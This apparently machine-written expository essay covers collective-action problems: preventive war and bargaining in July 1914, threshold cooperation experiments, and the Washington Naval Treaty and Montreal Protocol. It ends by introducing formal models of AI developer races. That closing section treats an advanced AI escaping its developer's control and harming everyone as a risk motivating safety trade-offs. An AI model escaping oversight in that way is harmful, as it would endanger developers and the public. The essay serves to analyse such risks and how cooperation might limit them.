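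Trachtenberg did agree that many Germans wanted a *preventive* war, one fought now because the balance of power will be worse later. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent in four years. In May 1914 Moltke told the German foreign minister that Germany could still match its enemies but would not be able to in two or three years. Bethmann Hollweg later admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war."

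A government can have this motive even if it is sure that nobody is about to attack. Suppose peace is worth 3, war today is worth −3, and war three years from now is worth −8 because the enemy will be stronger. If *q* is the chance that war will come anyway, waiting is worth 3(1 − *q*) − 8*q*, or 3 − 11*q*. War today is better if *q* is above about 55 percent. A government that thinks war is inevitable will therefore choose it now, and so help to make its prediction come true.

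Trachtenberg found similar thinking on the other side. On 30 July the second most senior French general, Édouard de Castelnau, wrote that France would never find a better strategic opportunity. A week later, with the war already under way, Poincaré thought the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept an American offer of mediation. Dale Copeland answered that these parallels were misleading. He argued that France and Russia preferred peace or a negotiated settlement but correctly believed that Germany would allow neither, and that Germany preferred a war on the continent to a limited punishment of Serbia.

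Van Evera's ranking of Germany's preferences is close to Copeland's. Van Evera thought Germany's leaders probably preferred war with France and Russia to the status quo, but preferred the status quo to a war that included Britain. If so, Germany was gambling that Britain would stay out. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the crisis distinguish these two wars from two smaller outcomes, in which Serbia either suppresses its extremists under pressure or is destroyed without a wider war.

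If Copeland is right, the crisis resembled Schelling's game with one dangerous player. Russia and France had reason to mobilise early even if they understood Germany correctly, and reassuring them about German intentions would only have misled them.

Lieber (2007) went further in *The New History of World War I*, arguing that Germany's leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent and knew that it would probably be long and bloody. In his view, fear that their enemies would move first was not why they attacked. Trachtenberg describes research that supports the point about a long war. As early as 1905, Moltke expected that even a war against France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle", and some general staff studies concluded that Germany could not surround and destroy the French army as planned.

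This weakens the claim that confidence in a quick victory caused the war. But a general who expects a long war may still fear delay, because he wants to avoid losing a province in the first week. The expectation of a long war also fits badly with a carefully planned German bid for domination, since Germany had made few economic preparations for such a war and was spending only about 3.5 percent of its national income on its armed forces.

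Trachtenberg based his own case against an accidental war on mobilisation. Germany's plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so it could not wait while Russia mobilised. Russian leaders understood this when they began their secret preparations on 25 July. If they knew that these preparations might provoke a German attack, they accepted a risk of war and did not lose control of their armies. Schuker and Copeland thought that Germany would have gone to war anyway and had delayed mainly so that Russia would be blamed.

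Historians have argued about the war's origins for more than a century, and 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016) calls each consensus fragile and short-lived. The weakest version of the escalation account is that nobody chose anything dangerous, because Austria-Hungary decided to attack Serbia, Germany encouraged it and Russia decided to resist, all before the military timetables became pressing. Lebow (2014), in *What can international relations theory learn from the origins of World War I?*, observes that leaders tended to exaggerate the constraints on themselves and the freedom of everyone else, so their statements that they had no choice are poor evidence.

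### Why nobody struck a bargain

Two people died in the Sarajevo assassination, and about 8.5 million soldiers died in the war that followed. The dispute was about more than those two deaths, because Austria-Hungary's leaders believed that Serbian nationalism threatened their empire's survival. But by 25 July Serbia had accepted most of Austria-Hungary's ultimatum. The demand it refused most clearly was that Austro-Hungarian officials take part in its investigation of the assassination.

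James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why governments do not settle such disputes without fighting. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 20 in a war. Each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting. Both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30, so their disagreement and hopes of winning are not enough to explain a war.

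An advantage for the side that attacks first can make a peaceful bargain impossible. If the attacker wins 65 percent of the time, each state can expect 45 by attacking, so only divisions between 45 and 55 will keep the peace. If the attacker wins 75 percent of the time, each can expect 55, and no division of 100 gives both states that much. Both would still do better with an even split than with a war, but neither can trust the other to keep to it.

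Fearon also pointed to promises that nobody can enforce. Russia could have offered in 1914 never to use its larger army against Germany, but its government in 1917 could have broken that promise. Jervis had already argued that leaders cannot bind their successors. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that governments hide what they are willing to fight for, because bluffing may win them a better deal. Germany's hope that Britain would stay neutral is a plausible example. A clearer British warning might have changed German policy, but it might also have encouraged Russia and France to take more risks.

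Trachtenberg was struck by how little the continental governments discussed what a settlement might contain. But on 28 July the Kaiser suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, on the border, and hold it until Serbia carried out its promises. Grey put forward a similar plan in London the next day. Bethmann Hollweg passed on the Kaiser's idea without much urgency at first. He pressed Austria-Hungary seriously to negotiate only when it became clear that Britain would probably fight.

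Trachtenberg explained this delay by the way governments bargain in a crisis. They have little reason to make concessions until war looks likely, so the threat of war may have to grow before serious talks can start. But by then each side is also preparing to fight. The fear of moving second probably did the most harm at this stage. Bethmann Hollweg sent his strongest appeal to Vienna in the early hours of 30 July, and Russia ordered general mobilisation at six o'clock that evening. Even if Austria-Hungary had been willing, it would have had less than a day to agree to terms before Germany's generals began to worry about the time they were losing.

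## Laboratory groups facing a shared disaster threshold

In laboratory games, researchers can change one feature, keep the rest the same and watch what people do when they play for money, whereas no one can rerun July 1914 with one fewer great power or a clearer British warning. Several of these games contain a disaster threshold, which experimenters usually reverse. To avoid disaster, the group has to pay at least a certain total into a common fund, rather than keep harmful activity below a certain total. Paying into the fund therefore represents holding back, and keeping the money represents going ahead.

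In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and four colleagues published the experiment that many later ones copy. Each group had six students, who received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every student privately chose to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a "climate account" and then saw what the others had paid. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the students kept whatever money they had left. If it held less, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing all of that money, depending on their group. The students knew their group's risk before they began, and ten groups played at each level.

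| Risk of losing everything | Groups that reached €120 | Average total paid | Expected money left if all pay €20 | Expected money left if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €118 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €92 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €73 | €20 | €36 |

When the risk of loss was 90 percent, the groups that failed fell only a little short. Their members had paid nearly €20 each and then probably lost the rest. At 10 percent, the students would have done best to pay nothing and miss the target. By paying €73 between them, they cut what each could expect to take home from €36 to about €25.

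Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, worked out which outcomes of this game are equilibria. Nobody paying is always an equilibrium. Payments that total exactly €120 are also an equilibrium, as long as no player pays more than €40 multiplied by the risk. At a 90 percent risk that limit is €36, so three players could pay €36 each while the other three pay €4 each. Everyone wants the group to reach the target, but each player would prefer to be one of the three who pay €4. A player can try to do this by paying little in the early rounds and leaving the others to make up the difference, but if too many players try it, the group runs out of rounds before reaching the target.

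### A known threshold and an unknown one

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, suspected that groups would nearly always succeed if they knew the threshold and could communicate. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each chip bought paid every student in the group €0.05, but if the group's total fell below the threshold, each student lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a total for the group and made nonbinding pledges of how many chips they would each buy.

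When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight groups out of ten avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel picked it afterwards. Nine of the ten groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth still had a 93 percent chance of disaster. Groups that knew neither the threshold nor the exact loss did about as badly.

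When students knew the threshold, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when they didn't, 82 percent bought fewer. Students who didn't know the threshold proposed higher totals than those who did, but their groups bought an average of 77 chips instead of 151. In the follow-up questionnaire, students said they had used their proposals to get others to contribute.

The two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold each had one member who bought far fewer chips than promised. A player who buys none of the expected 15 chips saves €6, and the ten players together lose €150.

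### Why a range changes the game

A simpler game shows why knowing the threshold matters so much. Ten players each lose 20 if the group gives less than 100 in total. This game has two equilibria. In the first, everyone gives 10, and nobody gains by giving less because saving even 1 would mean losing 20. In the second, nobody gives anything, and nobody gains by giving alone because one person would have to pay 100 to avoid losing 20. Everyone prefers the first. If each player can give only 10 or nothing, the game is a stag hunt in which giving is the better choice only when all nine others give.

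Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, so that it still averages 100. Within that range, each additional unit lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. It costs the giver 1 and saves the giver an expected 0.2, which is 1 percent of 20. Below 50, a unit saves nothing unless further giving takes the total past 50. Giving nothing is therefore the dominant choice, and each player expects to lose 20. But a unit within the range saves the ten players 2 in total, twice what it costs. If everyone gave 15, the total would reach 150, the disaster could not happen and each player would lose 15 instead of 20, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma.

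The smallest viable coalition has eight members. If eight players give 18.75 each, they reach the total of 150 that removes the risk, and each gives less than the 20 they would otherwise lose. Seven players would have to give more than 21 each, which exceeds that loss, and giving less would not leave them ahead either. The two players outside the coalition of eight avoid the loss without paying.

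If the range has width *W*, giving one more unit within it saves the giver 20/*W*, so giving can pay only if *W* is 20 or less.

| Range of the threshold | One more unit saves the giver | It saves the group | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 105 | 2 | 20 | Coordination |
| 90 to 110 | 1 | 10 | On the dividing line |
| 80 to 120 | 0.5 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50 to 150 | 0.2 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |

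As in the earlier 100-player game, adding players would increase how much each contributed unit benefits the group, but not how much it benefits the giver.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If the players know the threshold but the loss could be anything from 10 to 30, each still expects to lose 20 if the total falls short.

### How narrow the range has to be

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) by adding three narrower threshold ranges to two of their 2012 results. In their game, an expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5 cents it pays back. Within a range of *W* chips, it also reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15/*W*. This reduction equals the chip's cost when *W* is 15.8, so groups should be able to cooperate with a range of 10 chips but not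 with a range of 20.

| Threshold | Average chips per group | Result in ten groups | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 8 avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and 6 had a 30 to 80% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | None had any chance | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | None had any chance | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

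To be completely safe, a group in the third row needed only five more chips than a group in the second, or half a chip per player. Yet groups in the third row bought 36 fewer on average. Even the most generous of them bought only 139, one chip below the lowest possible threshold.

The theory was better at predicting where cooperation would fail than what people would do after it failed. In the last three rows, purely selfish players would have bought no chips, but many students bought exactly ten, the number they could get cheaply.

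The dividing line is this sharp only because every threshold in the range was equally likely. Suppose instead that the threshold in the simpler game follows a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 5. Each player then has reason to keep giving until the total reaches about 105, which leaves a 17 percent chance of disaster. The group would do best to continue to about 112, where the chance is below 1 percent. If the standard deviation is larger than about 8, a player never gains by giving one more unit. Under real uncertainty, groups may therefore cooperate to some extent but stop too early, whereas groups in the experiment either succeeded or collapsed.

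Governments also meet repeatedly and may learn more about a threshold as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied this with 240 people in groups of six. The rules were close to Milinski's, except that players in groups that missed the target always lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew the target was $120. Others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and halfway through the game some of these received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

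| What players knew about the target | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The narrower warning clearly increased payments in the second half of the game. The improvement from 42 to 61 percent is less certain, because with only ten groups of each kind it could be luck. Players who received the narrower warning could have made themselves completely safe by paying $22 each, or $132 per group, but only two of the ten groups reached that total. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of disaster.

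The groups in the second row behaved much more like perfect cooperators than like selfish players, so the 42 percent is not evidence that they failed to cooperate. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that a perfectly cooperative group facing that much uncertainty would have paid only about $107 and accepted a 56 percent chance of the loss. Selfish players would have paid about $11. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment is better evidence that uncertainty destroys cooperation, because their groups would always have done best by removing the risk completely.

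All these players knew the odds. Dannenberg, Löschel, Paolacci and colleagues (2015), in *On the Provision of Public Goods*, found that groups did even worse when they did not know how likely each possible threshold was. A government considering the collapse of an ice sheet or a fishery is closer to this kind of uncertainty.

### When a target leaves no margin

A group that aims for exactly the required total fails if one member falls short. Huynh and colleagues saw this when they had AI language models play Milinski's game. Six copies of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always paid 2 in every round, never missed the target. When the researchers replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, which usually paid 2 for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of models that tended to pay more than their share could still reach the target without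 the missing payment.

The models are a poor guide to how people respond to danger. Four of the five tested contributed about the same at a 10 percent risk as at 90 percent, and four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. A group of models that avoids disaster may just be dividing the target by six. However, an exact target has the same weakness whatever the reason somebody stops contributing, and that weakness also explains why two human groups failed with a known threshold of 150.

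### Larger groups in repeated dilemmas

Without a threshold, repetition can give people a reason to cooperate. Going ahead earns more at any one moment, but a player may hold back so that the others keep holding back too. In *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) examined how well this works in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Each game lasted a minute on average and ended at random, and players could change their choice at any time. They earned points at a rate of 14 if everyone held back and 10 if nobody did. A player who went ahead alone earned 18, and one who held back alone earned 6.

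These four payoffs were the same for every group size, so a member of a group of nine had no more to gain by breaking a general agreement than a member of a pair. But players held back 57 percent of the time in pairs and only 13 percent of the time in groups of nine. Only pairs and groups of three got better at cooperating with practice. In groups of four or more, most cooperation disappeared within the first minute.

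Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do. Suppose that each player begins by holding back but will stop for good if anyone else goes ahead. If each of the others is 80 percent likely to hold back at the start, cooperation survives the start 80 percent of the time in a pair. In a group of nine, it survives only 17 percent of the time, because all eight others have to hold back. A player can therefore have good reason to doubt that the whole group will cooperate, even while trusting each of the others individually.

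Cooperation also fell by about 12 percentage points when a player could earn 22 instead of 18 by going ahead alone, and by about 9 percentage points when a player who held back alone earned 2 instead of 6. Group size made less difference in these harsher games because even pairs cooperated less.

In another version, players could use a slider to hold back partially. They cooperated far less than when they had to choose between holding back fully and not at all, even though small concessions might have helped them build trust. Few were willing to move the slider up first. The experiment had only three sessions of each version, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Still, the result gives little support to the hope that rivals who cannot agree to stop will find it easier to slow down gradually.

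Communication can partly offset the disadvantage of size. Martínez-Martínez and Normann describe experiments by Boczoń and colleagues with two, four and ten players, in which players coordinated better when they could talk. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports a similar benefit in a threshold game, even when players could share only their mood and expectations. Committed free riders ignored these messages, but the other players became more willing to continue after the group had fallen behind.

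### From students to states and companies

The dividing line between success and failure in Barrett and Dannenberg's game depends on the ratio of the loss to the cost of a chip, so it would stay in the same place if both sums were a billion times larger. For the same reason, no single percentage of uncertainty marks that line in every situation. A group that stands to lose more, relative to the cost of prevention, can cooperate with a wider range of possible thresholds. But a game played for €15 cannot show how people behave when they fear for their country's survival. They might pay more than the calculation requires, or refuse to believe the warning.

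Students in these games usually start out equal, unlike states and companies. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment that created inequality by making three of the six players pay the maximum for the first three rounds while the others paid nothing. The players who had paid nothing were then richer, but they continued to pay much less unless all six could announce what they intended to pay. Announcements let the richer players promise to make up the difference, and groups that could make them avoided disaster much more often.

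A government also negotiates on behalf of other people. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski and other researchers had some students elect representatives to play the threshold game for them. Voters tended to choose selfish players, who paid less than their share and left fairer players to make up most of the shortfall. Their groups could still avoid disaster, but those who paid least gained the most. This suggests experiments with individuals may make international bargaining look fairer than it is.

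The main difference between these games and an arms race is that the games have no winner. A student who pays nothing keeps some extra money but gains no power over the others. Germany built its fleet to change its position relative to Britain, and a company may hope to take its rivals' customers. Both motives would remain reasons to go ahead even if everybody knew exactly where the disaster threshold was. The experiments are therefore most informative about dangers that all sides want to avoid and none expects to profit from.

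The players also could punish anyone who let the group down only by paying less themselves. Governments have other means, such as refusing to trade with countries that stay outside a treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg thought such penalties were necessary when scientists' estimates of a threshold were too imprecise for the fear of crossing it to keep countries in line.

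## The Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, contains the kind of trade penalty that Barrett and Dannenberg thought necessary, and every government has joined it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no such penalty. It kept the three largest navies from starting new battleships for about 14 years and ended when one member left.

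### Washington, 1922

After the First World War the German fleet was gone, but the United States and Japan were building battleships on a large scale and Britain was preparing to do the same. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American ships and naming the British and Japanese ships he proposed scrapping as well. Three months later the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting their capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers).

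| Power | Capital ships kept | Their tonnage | Long-term limit in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The five powers had to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of old and unfinished ships, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025). That equals about 46 battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed, 35,000 tons. Britain laid down two new battleships in December 1922 under a special exception, but none of the three largest navies laid down another until 1937.

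Japan agreed to have only the third-largest navy, although Germany had refused to settle for the second-largest before 1914. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty limiting Japan's fleet would also shrink the American fleet, which was the greater threat to Japan. Moderate Japanese politicians also worried that an arms race would hurt the economy.

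The hardest argument was over the ratio. Naval Gazing (2018) explains that Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage because its planners had calculated that they needed this much to win in the western Pacific. They assumed that an attacking fleet had to be 1.5 times the size of the defender's. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, which was too small to attack under this rule. At 60 percent, it would be 1.67 times the size, which was large enough. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that the Japanese government would settle for 60 percent if it had to. In return for Japan accepting 60 percent, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for them to attack Japan.

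As before 1914, battleships were slow to build and naval budgets were public, so each navy could see most of what the others were doing. The treaty specified which capital ships each power could keep (FCDO, 1924). Governments had to scrap the rest by fixed deadlines and tell each other the size and starting date of every replacement. There were no inspectors, and some navies cheated on weight. When the Italian cruiser Gorizia docked at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British discovered that it was over the limit. But no navy managed to hide a battleship, which would have mattered far more than adding a few hundred or even a couple of thousand tons to improve a cruiser.

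### How the rivalry moved to cruisers

For smaller warships other than aircraft carriers, the treaty limited size but not number. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, these ships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. The five powers soon began building cruisers up to the maximum size. Britain, the United States and Japan tried to agree on cruiser numbers at Geneva in 1927 but failed.

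In London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan succeeded in setting limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Article 1 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (on NavWeaps) also committed all five powers not to start replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936. France and Italy did not join the cruiser limits.

Rivalry also shifted to naval aviation. The Washington treaty let the United States and Japan each finish two capital ships, otherwise due to be scrapped, as aircraft carriers. The two Japanese ships, Akagi and Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

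Many Japanese officers had never accepted the ratio, and they gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. Under its terms, one member's withdrawal ended the treaty for everyone, because neither Britain nor the United States would have stayed at a fixed limit while Japan built freely. For this kind of agreement, the smallest viable coalition (*k*) included all three of the largest navies.

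Britain, France and the United States tried to preserve part of the system with a treaty in 1936. The treaty, held by the National Library of New Zealand, limited battleship guns to 14 inches but raised the limit to 16 if any of the Washington powers failed to accept the smaller size by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and that November it began building Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

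The only penalty for leaving the treaty was that the others would build again, and Japanese leaders underestimated it. In July 1940 the U.S. Congress approved 1.3 million tons of new warships of all kinds in a single law, more than four times the tonnage of capital ships that the treaty had allowed Japan. Katō had been right that the limits held back the United States more than Japan, because Japan could never have afforded three-fifths of what the Americans could build.

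### Montreal, 1987

In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. According to an OECD study of the Montreal Protocol, a tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released. Each country therefore got all the benefit of its own CFCs and only a small part of the harm.

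The Montreal Protocol first required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Later revisions banned them completely and extended the treaty to other chemicals. The treaty could take effect only once it had been ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, and it did so in January 1989.

The treaty also banned trade in CFCs between members and non-members, and later in products such as refrigerators that contained them. Its negotiators hoped to stop factories from moving to countries outside the agreement. Scott Barrett, the economist who ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, has long argued that the ban's more important effect was to shrink the market open to outsiders as more countries joined, until staying out cost more than giving up CFCs. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate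 Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes this as a tipping point that "all but forced" the remaining countries to join.

In the 100-player game, each country gains 1 by using CFCs and lowers every other country's payoff by 0.05. Suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that when two countries stop trading, each loses 0.02. The table shows one country's payoff from each choice, leaving out the damage from other countries' CFCs, which is the same either way.

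| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.78 | 0.80 |
| 50 | −0.98 | 0 |
| 75 | −0.48 | −0.50 |
| 99 | 0 | −0.98 |

Without the trade ban, a country's payoff is always 1 higher if it stays out. The ban makes joining the better choice once 75 others have joined, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But it makes a small treaty worse for its members, because they lose trade with most of the world. A treaty now needs at least 44 members, up from 22, for them to do better than with no treaty, and between 44 and 75 members, each would still gain by leaving.

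The minimum participation rule deals with this problem. If the treaty in the example takes effect only after 76 countries ratify, a country that ratifies early risks nothing, since neither the restrictions nor the trade ban applies until then. Once they apply, no member wants to leave. Heal and Kunreuther call such a group a tipping set, meaning that when its members all make a choice, that choice becomes the best one for everyone else. The Montreal Protocol's rule counted the members' share of consumption as well as their number, because a trade ban hurts outsiders only if the members make up a large part of the market.

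### How the membership grew

Only 46 countries ratified the Montreal Protocol at first, but they included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. About a decade after the treaty took effect, the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre counted 170 members. Membership became universal in 2009 and now stands at 198.

Heal and Kunreuther cite Wagner's study of when countries ratified, which concluded that each ratification made others more likely. That fits Barrett's argument, but the trade ban is not the only possible explanation. When some countries adopt a new technology, others can become more likely to adopt it too. American companies paid to develop engines and refineries for unleaded petrol, which made it cheaper for other countries to adopt. Parts of Italy then sold unleaded petrol before the law required it because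 German tourists needed it for their cars. Substitutes for CFCs also became cheaper and better as more countries needed them.

Taiwan is a better test of the ban. It could not join the treaty because the United Nations does not recognise it as a state, but members could trade with an outsider that met all the same limits. Taiwan, a large exporter of electronics, met them. It had no vote and received no money from the treaty's fund, so it probably complied in large part to keep its export markets.

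China and India could supply their own huge markets, so the trade ban alone did not persuade them to join. They wanted richer countries to pay for the change. Gallagher describes the June 1990 meeting in London, where about sixty countries met to renegotiate the treaty. They created a fund to cover the extra costs of poorer members, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer countries also received a grace period in which they could increase their CFC use. The payments resemble the share of the gains that two disarming states could offer a third in Zagare's example.

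In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund over the next three years, including $335 million left unspent from earlier, the Ozone Secretariat reports. Members can also punish a country that joins and then breaks the rules. In 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, chemicals that replaced CFCs but also damage ozone. This was the first time they had done this to any country, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

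### Why Kyoto did not tip

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases from industrialised countries, also had a minimum participation rule. At least 55 countries had to ratify it before it could take effect, including enough industrialised ones to account for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew in 2011. The rule gave countries no reason to join or stay, because outsiders could go on trading with members as before and share any benefit to the climate without cutting their own emissions.

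A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period. It could avoid this penalty by leaving the treaty or refusing a new target. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that tighter limits would not have helped, because a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance.

Copying Montreal's trade ban in a climate treaty would be difficult. CFCs were in a limited range of products, but almost everything a country exports takes energy to make. Governments might not believe that others would really cut off so much trade, and many would consider such a ban illegitimate. Barrett therefore recommended separate agreements for individual gases and industries, some of which would be easier to enforce.

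Governments later did this for HFCs, a group of gases that trap a great deal of heat but do not harm the ozone layer. They added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol in 2016, and 173 members had ratified the change by July 2026. From 2033, members that ratified it are due to stop trading in HFCs with countries that have not ratified it.

### Was Montreal an easy case?

The most serious objection to using the Montreal Protocol as a model is that the United States, its most important member, hardly faced a dilemma. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the treaty's value to the country, which came mainly from preventing skin cancer deaths.

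| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US acts alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion | $1,342 billion |
| All countries take part | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |

By these figures, cutting CFCs was worth about 65 times its cost to the United States even if no other country did the same, so cutting them was its dominant choice. But the United States would gain another $2.2 trillion if the rest of the world took part, which gave it a strong reason to threaten and pay other countries until they did. Poorer countries faced more of a dilemma because they had more urgent uses for their money and expected to need many more refrigerators.

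A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Governments negotiating over fossil fuels have no comparable group of producers who would gain from a ban. Still, phasing out CFCs looks easier in hindsight than it did at the time. DeSombre points out that negotiations began when nobody was sure how bad the damage was or how much it would cost to prevent. Many replacements were not yet on the market in 1987, and the treaty gave companies a reason to develop them.

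### The illegal CFC-11

Members had agreed that by 2010 they would stop producing CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. In May 2018 the American atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that somebody was probably still making it. The amount in the air was falling, but since 2012 it had been falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, and thought the source was in eastern Asia.

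The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam companies in China, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the gas by combining measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Nobody has established where all of the rest came from.

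Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the increase. The remaining emissions come mainly from old foam and equipment.

The treaty had relied on governments to report their own production, and the problem did not appear in those reports. Scientists found it because they could measure the gas far from the factories. They could trace it to particular provinces only because two stations happened to be downwind, and large parts of the world have no station nearby. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed adding stations but could not agree on the arrangements, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also have not explained why the air contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than reported emissions would produce.

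The Montreal Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that actual emissions are much higher than assumed. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) describes research suggesting that these leaks and spacecraft debris could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

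The last full official assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The next is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). Unusual weather made the 2026 ozone hole the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements. But it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much of the ozone-destroying chemicals as it did in 2000, and NOAA (2026) still expects the layer to recover later this century.

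### Four conditions to check elsewhere

Neither treaty proves that an agreement will work in another field, but the differences between them suggest what to look for.

1. **Observable conduct.** Members need to detect a breach before it gives someone an advantage that the others cannot undo. Navies could spot a new battleship years before it was ready to fight. The illegal CFC-11 went unreported for about six years, which would have been disastrous in an arms race but did limited harm to the ozone layer, where damage builds up slowly.
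2. **Few enough key players.** The number that matters is how many participants could ruin the result by staying out. Three navies could do so in 1922, and a handful of producing countries in 1987. Montreal could start with 46 members because most of the other countries used few CFCs.
3. **A penalty for staying out.** It has to cost an outsider more than restraint would, and members have to be willing to impose it even though they lose trade as well. A penalty that applies only after a country leaves may come too late if the country expects to win a war first.
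4. **No easy substitute arena.** Rivals must not be able to get the same advantage by a route that the agreement leaves open. Substitutes helped Montreal, because people who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas was inside. They weakened the Washington treaty, because the navies wanted power over one another, and cruisers and aircraft carriers could provide it too.

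## Formal models of a race between AI developers

An advanced AI system could escape its developer's control and harm everyone, including the developer, whereas a new battleship endangered only other navies. Companies racing to build such a system therefore each have some reason to hold back, since even the winner might be harmed. Researchers have built mathematical models to find out how strong that reason is. In some models greater danger slows the race, and in others it makes no difference or even speeds the race up.

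### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster for everyone, so the winner's precautions alone determine the risk to all.

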